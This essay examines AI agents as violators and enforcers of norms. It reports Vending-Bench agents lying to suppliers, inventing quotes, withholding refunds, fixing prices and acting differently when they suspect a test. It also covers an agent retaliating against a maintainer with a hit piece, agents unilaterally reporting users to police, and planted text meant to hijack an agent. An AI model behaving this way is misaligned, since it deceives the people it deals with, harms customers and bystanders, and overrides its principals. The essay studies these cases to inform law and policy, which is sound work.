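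## Simulations with AI agents as violators and as enforcers

In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, a machine did one small job, such as reporting ten die rolls. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco company Andon Labs, tests what agents do when they run a whole business for an owner. It gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine, then scores the model on its bank balance after a simulated year.

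### A year in charge of a vending machine

The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the game ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to swap the goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A year in the game takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

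In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in a July 2026 round knew their rivals were AI systems but not which model ran which machine, because the agents went by human pseudonyms.

The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and that it should do whatever it takes to increase that balance. A page titled *Andon Labs*, in a set of notes on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that also threatened to shut down agents that earned too little. Taken at face value, these instructions come from an owner who cares about nobody else, which is the case Russell worried about. The same models might behave better if their owner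 had not told them to do whatever it takes.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, ended its solo games with about $8,000 on average, some of which it got by lying. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the model told one supplier it bought 500 units a month "exclusively from you" while also buying elsewhere, and got a 40% discount. It also made up competing quotes. According to Inc., the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes.

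In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, and it sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock. Mythos Preview went further and turned a competitor into a wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, an interview with Andon Labs' chief executive Lukas Petersson.

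Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and finds no case of the lying or power-seeking those models had shown. In one game, Opus 4.8 agreed on prices with its rivals and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because two models with identical tendencies would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but email volume doesn't fully explain the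 gap, because a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model decides what to refuse by how easily an act could be detected, not by how much harm it does. If so, it is somewhat like Robbie, who responds to liability by acting undetectably.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games in July, against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Libero's *Cosa succede se l'IA prende il controllo di un'attività commerciale*, an Italian news report, describes one such deal. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a bottle of water, which cost the agents $1.50, for less than $2.15. The other two agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

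A simple example shows why one cent mattered so much. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest and divide evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three machines makes a daily profit of 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. If one cheats by charging $2.14, it makes 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 and the others make nothing. The cheat gains $12.70 that day, but if the others respond with a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, two days of war cost it $13.00.

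Opus 5 behaved no better. It proposed minimum prices to GPT-5.6 Sol while quietly cutting prices on its most profitable products. It also promised Kimi K3 that it would not lower its water price for the rest of the year. Twelve days later, after GPT-5.6 Sol had cut its own price, Opus 5 lowered its water price from $2.45 to $2.29.

Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the next Claude model, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 did not collude either, but all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

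Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This is a sensible precaution because models often misremember prices.

### Crimes, broken promises and sharp practice

Russell's argument depends on which of these acts the law already forbids, but press reports tend to list them all together. This sorting by American law is approximate because no court has ruled on acts in a vending machine simulation.

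| Act | In a real market |
|---|---|
| Agreeing prices with rivals, or dividing products among them | Unlawful, and often a crime |
| Threatening a price war to hold rivals to an agreed price | Unlawful as part of the same scheme |
| Inventing a competing quote | Can be fraud if the supplier relies on it |
| Refusing a refund for faulty goods, or promising one and not paying | Usually a breach of contract or of consumer law |
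| Knowingly keeping goods that the supplier forgot to charge for | The buyer usually still owes the money or the goods |
| Making a rival depend on one's supplies | Lawful in itself, doubtful once the supplier dictates the rival's prices |
| Sending a rival to an expensive supplier | Probably lawful, unless the rival relied on a lie |
| Charging a desperate rival a high markup | Lawful |
| Breaking a price-fixing agreement | Lawful, and usually good for customers |

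Most of the worst conduct is in the top half of the table, so Vending-Bench is better evidence of what agents do when nobody enforces the law than of gaps in the law. Stricter laws wouldn't have helped the customer who was owed $3.50, because he already had a good claim that was too small to be worth suing over.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces in price wars, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These truces are price-fixing agreements that keep prices up, so customers gain when an agent breaks one, and it is odd to hold that against the agent. It is still reasonable to worry about an agent that breaks its word so readily, because it might also break promises that benefit other people.

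Selling chocolate to desperate competitors perhaps comes closest to Russell's lawful but harmful acts. But the buyers presumably preferred expensive stock to an empty machine. They were worse off only compared with buying from a more generous seller, and people disagree about how generous a competitor has to be.

### Whether misconduct paid

If honest agents always earned less, owners would keep replacing them with dishonest ones. The solo results don't show such a pattern.

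| Model | Average balance after a solo year | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes; joined cartels in the Arena |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
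| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices |

The model that made the most money never lied. Opus 5.5 rejected cartels and made less than Opus 5, but these earnings come from solo games, where there are no rivals to collude with, so rejecting cartels can't have caused the difference. Each average comes from only five or six games.

Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, which had lied freely, but the reasons Andon Labs gives have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, paid honest ones about twice as much, and often left its machine nearly empty. It did better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, probably because it then forgot less of what had happened earlier.

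Refunds also cost little. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, or about $109 a game. GPT-5.6 Sol still won, finishing with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000 by TechFeed's figures. Its refunds per game were about 1.5% of its final balance. (TechRepublic and Libero both give $11,182 as Opus 5's competition result, but that was its solo score.)

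Some lies did save money, though, such as Opus 5.5's invented price of $1.00, which saved it 35 cents a can. Of two agents with equal business skill, the one that lied would earn more whenever suppliers believed it. This is hard to see when comparing the models because their business skill differs so much. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, so even the best model is missing most of the profit that better buying and pricing would bring. Once agents buy and price well, dishonesty may explain more of the difference in their profits.

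### What the agents thought they were doing

Some of the models suspected they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 was often aware of the simulation too. The models might therefore behave better with real customers, just as a person who bluffs at poker doesn't necessarily lie to suppliers.

In one game, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 noticed that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar deals. Both agents understood the rule, so the understanding that Russell thinks helps to restrain people was not enough here.

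Opus 4.8 was sometimes more careful when it suspected it was in a simulation, because it considered what punishment the designers might have built in. It turned down one deal as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks this model declined unethical acts mostly from fear of the consequences. An agent with that motive will stop declining them when it learns there are no consequences to fear. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains from collusion.

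### Reporting a rival

Agents in the Arena have a tool for reporting one another to the management for "unfair behavior". Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether somebody might report it. It concluded that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices, and joined.

At least one agent used the tool. Libero describes GPT-5.6 Sol rejecting Opus 5's proposal for minimum prices and reporting it to the management, apparently not for the first time. This roughly matches Hanson's prediction, since one owner's agent noticed a violation by another's and tried to have it punished. But GPT-5.6 Sol had itself proposed a minimum price for water, so it was hardly upholding a norm against price-fixing. A report might remove a competitor, so an agent loyal to its owner would send one whether or not it disapproved of price-fixing.

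Opus 5 was not punished. According to TechRepublic, every report received the same automatic reply, saying the report "may or may not be acted upon", and no one intervened. In terms of the deterrence formula, the agents were likely to notice a violation and somewhat willing to respond, but the sanction was zero. Opus 5 likewise reasoned in one game that it could ignore customers' refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

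The agents did find one sanction that worked without the management. When a competitor cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that a price war would ruin the competitor first and asked it to return to the agreed level. As Hanson predicted, the agents watched for violations and coordinated to discourage them, but the norm they enforced was a cartel's price agreement, which harmed customers. Boyd and Richerson had warned that punishment can stabilise almost any norm. Loyal agents are presumably most likely to enforce norms that benefit their owners.

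### High prices without an agreement

If agents form a cartel by email, an authority with access to their messages could prove it. Agents that raise prices without communicating are harder to stop, because American competition law generally requires an agreement. A shop that doesn't cut its price because it expects its rival to match the cut has not agreed to anything, but its customers still pay more. This is a much clearer example of a lawful but harmful act than anything in the Arena.

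In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The agents saw earlier prices and their own profits and could write notes for their future selves, but they could not talk to each other, and nobody told them to collude. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level.

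The instructions made a large difference. Agents charged less when their prompt reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, but their prices stayed above the competitive level. The agents' notes suggest that they avoided cutting prices so as not to start a price war. The same calculation applied to the bottled water, where two days of price war cancelled the gain from cheating, but here nobody had to propose a deal first.

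An owner could choose the more profitable wording by accident, by trying several and keeping the one that earned most, and she might not know why it worked. Neither she nor the agent would have done anything unlawful, and a court would have trouble finding a guilty mind.

Later work found related behaviour in other markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues let agents compete in several products at once, and the agents tended to divide the products between them. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other. How much they colluded also depended on the model, pressure from people in authority, and whether anyone was overseeing the sellers.

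*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* showed that agents can also exploit wording directly, by selectively misreading requests. If a neighbour asks for some of an agent's apples, for instance, the agent can hand over one and claim to have done as asked. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin found that the stronger models' written reasoning included both the ambiguity and the conflict with their own goals, so these models had not simply misunderstood. Russell's prediction that capable agents will find loopholes therefore has decent support, at least when the agent already has a goal that the loophole serves.

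### Paying to punish free riders

For Hanson, the more important experiments are those in which agents can give something up to discipline others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, had language models play a public goods game. In each round, agents joined either a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how much to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions could spend some of their own payoff to reward or punish one another.

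The design comes from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's 2006 experiment with human participants, in which each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Most participants avoided the group with sanctions at first, but nearly all had moved there by the end.

Some language models built up a high level of cooperation and kept it, some cooperated on and off, some cooperated less and less, and others stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Surprisingly, OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had serious trouble cooperating, while some ordinary models that answer straight away cooperated consistently.

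One possible explanation is that the reasoning models inferred that a selfish player would neither contribute nor punish. Hanson's reply requires agents capable enough to detect violations, but the same ability may also lead them to leave enforcement to others when that serves them better. This possibility is worrying for his argument, but the evidence comes from models that are now nearly two years old, and developers have changed how they train reasoning models several times since then. The study also can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

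Vallinder and Hughes reported a more hopeful result in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents took turns deciding how much to give to a partner, who received twice what the donor gave. Donors had some information about how the partner had treated others. After each generation, the agents that had accumulated the most resources survived and passed on their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, and did even better when they could give up resources to punish others. Groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not benefit from this option.

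The selection in that experiment resembles a market in which owners copy the agents that earn most. One model developed useful punishment and two did not, and results for the same model varied from run to run. A developer probably could not have predicted which kind of society its model would produce without running a simulation.

Every agent in these groups ran on the same model, which may have made cooperation easier. A player facing copies of himself has good reason to expect them to do what he does. The agents in a supermarket queue would come from several developers, and some would be old or cheap models.

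Agents seem to agree more easily on a shared practice when nobody loses by it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on one name, and a large enough group of agents that always used a different name could make everyone else switch to it.

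This helps with one difficulty in Hanson's reply, since agents have to agree on what counts as queue-jumping before they can punish it. But choosing a name is like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Once the others have settled, each agent does best to follow, so no one has to punish anyone. Waiting in a queue is different because an agent gains by jumping it.

### Reporting wrongdoing that nobody asked about

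An agent in the Arena has a reporting tool and a rival to beat. To study whether an agent would report wrongdoing without either, researchers have mostly let a model discover misconduct by the organisation it works for.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues staged cases in which an agent could report misconduct to outsiders such as a regulator, though no one had suggested it. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported less often when the task was more complicated, and when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. They reported substantially more often when a line in their instructions encouraged them to act morally.

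These are poor conditions for Hanson's watchful robots. Most agents will be busy with a complicated task when they see somebody else's violation, and their owners will seldom have told them to watch for violations by strangers. The agents in the experiment were also reporting their own side, which is almost the opposite of loyalty. A perfectly loyal agent would never do that, but it might report a stranger if its owner asked. A single sentence in the instructions could then be enough to get many agents to report strangers, if owners wanted to include it.

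Agents that are willing to report violations can also be wrong about them. The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its business had failed and decided to close it. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the daily fee of $2, which the owner still owed. The agent mistook the charges for theft and, though nobody had asked it to report anything, tried to report them to the FBI as a cybercrime.

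That model was much weaker than today's, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's report on the safety tests of a more capable model, describes a related risk. When testers gave the model access to email, told it to act boldly and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it sometimes locked those users out of systems or wrote to journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the evidence was incomplete or misleading. Someone who wanted to hurt a competitor could plant misleading evidence.

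Better judgement would not stop deliberate false reports like those in the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt.

### What these simulations leave open about Hanson's prediction

Hanson predicted that agents would police one another once nearly everyone had one. The customers in Vending-Bench had no agents of their own. They could complain individually, but they couldn't find out that Opus 5 was ignoring everyone's complaints, warn each other, or switch sellers as a group. If they had had agents that kept a shared list of unpaid refunds, refusing to buy from Opus 5 would have been in each customer's own interest, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid its refunds, would have gained the sales. Giving customers such agents seems to be the most useful experiment that no one has yet published.

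Giving the suppliers agents would be less straightforward. Opus 5.5's invented price would have failed if the new supplier's agent could have asked the old supplier's agent what the old supplier really charged. But sharing prices also makes it easier for competing suppliers to form a cartel, and competition law often restricts it.

An Arena game also has only three or four machines, so each agent can watch all the others and notice a single defection the same day. That makes it easier to hold a cartel together, and would also make it easier to punish an agent that cheated customers. Both would be harder in a market with ten thousand sellers, and the simulations provide almost no evidence about markets of that size.

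Small changes in wording altered how much agents charged and how often they reported wrongdoing. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. This is encouraging, but an indifferent owner can leave that instruction out, and the Arena's instructions resemble what such an owner might write.

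Claims about how AI agents behave also go out of date quickly. Opus 5 took part in cartels in every Arena game it played in July, but by September Opus 5.5 took part in none. OpenAI's models changed for the worse, from GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, to GPT-6 Sol, which did. Capability doesn't explain these changes, since the models in each pair were close in date and made similar profits. How each developer trained its models seems a likelier cause, and if so, a single release could change the behavior of millions of agents.

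Andon Labs now runs some of its tests outside simulation. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and try to make a profit in the real world, where customers can complain to their banks and suppliers can sue. One early venture, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177.

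## Lawful harm by deployed software, and how fast law responded

Ordinary software was making money for its owners at strangers' expense long before AI agents were available. Programs that buy up concert tickets, grab restaurant tables or recommend rents have existed long enough for legislators and courts to react, so their history is a fair test of Russell's claim that law can't keep up.

### Ticket bots

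A ticket bot buys tickets as soon as they go on sale, faster than a person can, and its owner resells them at a higher price. Fans then pay the mark-up or miss the event. American prosecutors charged the owners of Wiseguy Tickets in 2010, alleging that the company had been doing this since 2002. No federal law dealt with ticket bots at the time, so the prosecutors relied on general laws against fraud and computer crime.

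Some states acted earlier, but Congress did not pass the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act until 2016. The Act's wording, quoted by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, forbids circumventing a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted ticket limits or purchasing rules, but the Act does not ban bots themselves. *FTC and AGs Rally for Fans in Ticketmaster and Live Nation Lawsuit* (Singer, Chun and Stempson, 2025) explains that the Act also forbids selling tickets obtained through such circumvention if the reseller took part in the violation, could control it, or should have known about it.

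The Act therefore gives legal force to whatever rules the ticket seller has chosen. If the limit is four tickets each, a broker who gets round it with a thousand false accounts breaks the law. If a million fans' agents each buy four tickets in the first second, they probably don't break the law unless they trick a security check, but a fan without an agent still misses the concert, as when the broker buys the tickets.

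The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, brought its first case under it in January 2021, against three brokers in New York. Robertson reports in *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots* that they had bought more than 150,000 tickets. ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies, records a judgment of more than $31 million against them, but they had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. That is less than $25 a ticket, so a broker who made a bigger profit than that on each ticket would still have made money after paying.

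The next case did not come until 2025, when the FTC accused Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, of evading Ticketmaster's limits, including for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. The National Consumers League called this only the second enforcement of the Act in nearly a decade. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots*, Key replied that Ticketmaster had approved and supported its business and that both companies were obeying the law.

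In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. Ticketmaster says it is a victim of bots, but the FTC says the company knew what Key was doing, and Key allegedly resold some of its tickets on Ticketmaster's resale site. If the allegations are true, the business best placed to notice the bots also stood to profit from them. Hanson's watchful robots could have the same conflict of interest and keep quiet about violations they detect if their owners get a share of the profits.

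Enforcement may now pick up, almost ten years after Congress passed the Act. The FTC is under an executive order to "rigorously enforce" it, according to National Law Review's *The FTC BOTS Act*, and in March 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau named it as a priority. Ticketmaster has a simpler remedy, a feature that lets fans resell tickets at face value but blocks markups, which removes the broker's profit without anyone having to prove who ran which account.

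### Restaurant bookings

Bot owners did much the same thing to restaurants. *Restaurants eager for new law to crack down on reservation botting* (Flaks, 2024) describes how they booked tables in bulk, sold them online, and cancelled the unsold ones at the last minute. Some diners paid up to $1,000 for a table, not including the meal, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Black Market for Hot Restaurant Bookings Shut Down by Law* (2024). Restaurants were left with empty seats and angry customers. The BOTS Act didn't help them because it covers event tickets, not restaurant reservations.

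New York's legislature passed the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act in June 2024, the governor signed it in December, and it took effect on 17 February 2025. The act prohibits websites and apps from listing or selling a restaurant's tables without a written agreement with the restaurant. Weiss (2025) points out in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* that it doesn't prohibit the resale of bookings as such.

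Targeting the marketplace is clever because it has to advertise to find buyers, so the authorities can find it too. A bot is much harder to tell from a diner with a fast connection. The penalty is small, though. Westfair Online gives it as $1,000 for each day of illegal operation, which a seller could recover by selling one table at the top price. Victims can also sue for damages and legal fees, which may worry a seller more.

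The New York law wouldn't cover a diner whose agent books five tables and cancels four, because she sells nothing. It also wouldn't stop bots from hoarding campsites or hairdressers' appointments. Congress addressed a nearly identical practice in 2016, but only for tickets, so New York needed a separate law for restaurants. A standard against hoarding scarce bookings for resale might have covered tickets, restaurants, campsites and appointments, though people would still have argued in each case about what counts as hoarding.

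### Pricing software

German petrol stations began using pricing software widely in about 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied the results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). Stations must report every price change to a public database, but they don't have to say whether a person or a program chose the price. The researchers therefore looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly, for example by responding much faster to competitors, and inferred that these had adopted the software.

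Stations that had local competitors raised their profit margins by about 9% on average after adopting the software, while stations without competitors did not. In places with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

The loss to any one driver is small. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in that margin adds about 2.2 cents a litre, or €1.12 on a 50-litre tank. No driver would sue over that, and it isn't clear what the legal claim would be, since the study found higher margins but no agreement. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to guess which stations used the software. But it fits the experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in which GPT-4 agents kept prices high without communicating.

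RealPage, a company in Texas, sold software that recommended rents to competing American landlords, using private data they had all supplied. Each landlord dealt only with RealPage, so rivals did not meet to fix rents, and RealPage maintained that its product was lawful. Landlords had used such software since the mid-2000s, but it got little public attention until the news organisation ProPublica investigated it in October 2022.

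Tenants sued almost immediately. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states also sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, whose broad wording covers conspiracies of any design. In December 2024, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing software had cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month, for a total of about $3.8 billion in 2023.

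In October 2025, a group of landlords agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million, which is less than 4% of the estimated loss for 2023 alone. The following month, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, to train its models only on data at least a year old, and to let a court-appointed monitor check its compliance. The company paid no fine under that settlement and admitted no wrongdoing.

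New York and California also passed laws. New York's law, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It forbids using a shared pricing program as part of an agreement to restrain competition, or coercing a business into accepting the program's recommended price.

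Both laws seem likely to stop another case like RealPage. Neither clearly covers the kind of pricing seen at German petrol stations, where each seller's program watches public prices and learns by itself that a price war is unprofitable. Loyal agents with good models would not need a company like RealPage to pool their data, so the laws may ban the method these agents would use least.

### How long the law took

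The starting dates in this table are the earliest clear ones, and some of the practices may be older.

| Practice | In use by | Legal response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bots | 2002 | Federal ban on evading limits in 2016, first penalties in 2021 | 14 years, then 4 more |
| Resale of restaurant bookings online | 2021 | New York law in force in 2025 | About 4 years |
| Shared rent-setting software | Mid-2000s | Federal lawsuit in 2024, state laws in force from 2025 | About 20 years |

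These cases support Russell's underlying point. Even the fastest legal response took about four years, and an agent that could invent a new scheme every week would have abandoned the old one long before then. But his figure of hundreds of new laws a day looks far-fetched compared with three practices in two decades.

For about 17 years, hardly anyone outside the industry paid attention to rent-setting software. Lawsuits, a settlement and two statutes then followed within about three years. Better detection would have shortened that first period a great deal. It would have helped less with ticket bots, because fans had complained about them for years but lacked somebody willing to bring cases.

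### An attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

The problems AI agents have created are too recent for legislatures to have addressed them. In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. According to HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), the project had just begun to require a human to take responsibility for each contribution, after receiving many poor machine-written ones. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code under that rule.

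The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post of about 1,100 words. The post accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and portrayed him as an insecure man afraid of competition. But Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it, so that a newcomer could learn from it.

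The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and some goals and then leave it to work. Six days after the attack, the agent's owner came forward anonymously. The owner claimed not to have ordered the post or read it beforehand, and to have answered most of the agent's questions with replies like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down."

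Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted by itself, 20% that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an AI. He supports the first explanation with evidence that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but noted that an owner could very easily prompt one to do it.

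It is hard to see what the owner gained, so this is not quite the case Russell feared. It looks more like carelessness than loyalty. But the attack punished someone for enforcing a norm, much like the retaliation that made players in public goods games stop punishing free riders. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to its blog and not to his own account. If agents regularly respond to refusals this way, volunteers will start to wonder whether refusing is worth it.

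### What Shambaugh could do about it

It is unclear whether the post was unlawful, and no court has ruled on it. False factual claims that damage someone's reputation can be defamation, but American law generally protects harsh opinions. HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful ones. It thinks the second kind may suit cases where no human decided what the agent would say.

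The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose holding AI agents and the people who use them to objective standards, such as reasonable care, which avoids the question of what the agent intended. People would owe no less care when they use software in place of a person. Under that approach, telling an agent to respond without asking first would be evidence of negligence rather than an excuse.

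However, a lawsuit needs a defendant, and the owner is still anonymous. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the agent's deployer as unknown. Suing the companies behind the models would also be difficult, because the owner had switched between models from several providers, so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh could have asked a court to order GitHub, which hosts Matplotlib's code, to hand over the account's details. That would have cost money and taken months, and the details might not have identified the owner.

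He published his own version of events instead and asked the owner to shut the agent down. He also found clues to the owner's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. The agent's GitHub account went inactive soon after the owner came forward. Public disapproval probably achieved in about a week what would have taken a court months, but the owner lost only an account under an invented name.

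Another falsehood about Shambaugh that week ended quite differently. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, the reporter apologised, and readers left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. Shambaugh sees this as an example of reputation working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site needed their trust. The two cases differ in many ways, but having a known publisher with something to lose seems to have mattered more than how quickly people noticed.

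Some people tried to punish the agent directly. Commenters on Shambaugh's blog reported that others had filled the agent's pages with text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue, and with instructions meant to hijack the agent. Shambaugh noticed that chatbots often stopped answering when he asked them about the affair. He suspected their safety filters, but the commenters blamed the planted text. If they were right, the attempt to punish one agent also affected people who used chatbots to find out what had happened.

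### The flood of reports to curl

Many people, each doing something fairly harmless, together caused trouble for curl, a free data-transfer program that much other software relies on. In April 2019, the project began paying a bounty to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. People later started asking AI models to find flaws and submitting whatever came back. Many of the reports looked plausible but were nonsense, and volunteers had to read each one to find out.

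Suppose reporting a genuine flaw earns $500, and a machine-written report has a 2% chance of being right. The report is worth $10 on average to its sender, who may have spent a few minutes on it. If a volunteer needs three hours to check each report, the project's volunteers spend an average of 150 hours for every genuine flaw they find. The effort of writing a report by hand used to be enough to protect projects from too many bad reports, just as it protected employers from too many job applications.

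Curl had little legal recourse. Someone who invents a flaw to collect the reward may be committing fraud, but someone who believed a chatbot has only made a mistake. Even if curl could have traced the senders, a court probably would not have awarded it much for three hours of an unpaid volunteer's time.

On 26 January 2026, Stenberg, curl's lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments for bug reports would stop five days later, calling this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the project's warning that it would ban people who wasted its time and "ridicule" them "in public".

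Ridicule and bans deter only people who care what happens to the name they use. Ending the payments removes anyone's reason to send a bad report, and it would influence a loyal agent as much as a person. It also didn't require the project to identify senders or judge whether they meant well.

Ending the bounty also hurt honest researchers, who can no longer expect a reward for good reports. Tsai cites a Swedish report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports written with the help of AI, all of which had led to corrections. The project still wanted reports and kept a private channel for them. According to the website CoClaw, it returned in February to HackerOne, the company that had run the bounty with it. By May, Anthropic was offering its latest model to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, so maintainers could look for flaws themselves before outsiders reported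 them.

Matplotlib and curl both acted without waiting for a legislature. Matplotlib could refuse code and curl could stop paying, much as New York could take a diplomat's plates. Shambaugh had no such control over what an agent wrote about him on its own blog, and a better law would have helped most there. He has called for rules that would make agents identifiable and their owners traceable and liable, and that would require platforms to enforce them.

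### Harm that nobody noticed

The table includes only practices that somebody noticed and the law eventually addressed. It therefore can't show that only a few practices were harmful, and it can make the law look faster than it was. Suppose ten harmful practices began in 2005 and legislators had dealt with three of them by 2025. The average delay for those three could be ten years, which would look slow but tolerable, but that average would leave out the seven that had already gone on for twenty years.

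The cases that people noticed were also unusually easy to detect. Fans knew they had no ticket, and restaurants could count their empty tables. Economists could study the petrol stations because German law required every price change to be recorded in a database. Few markets have such a record, and an owner's agent that found a profitable trick in a market without one would have no reason to publish it.

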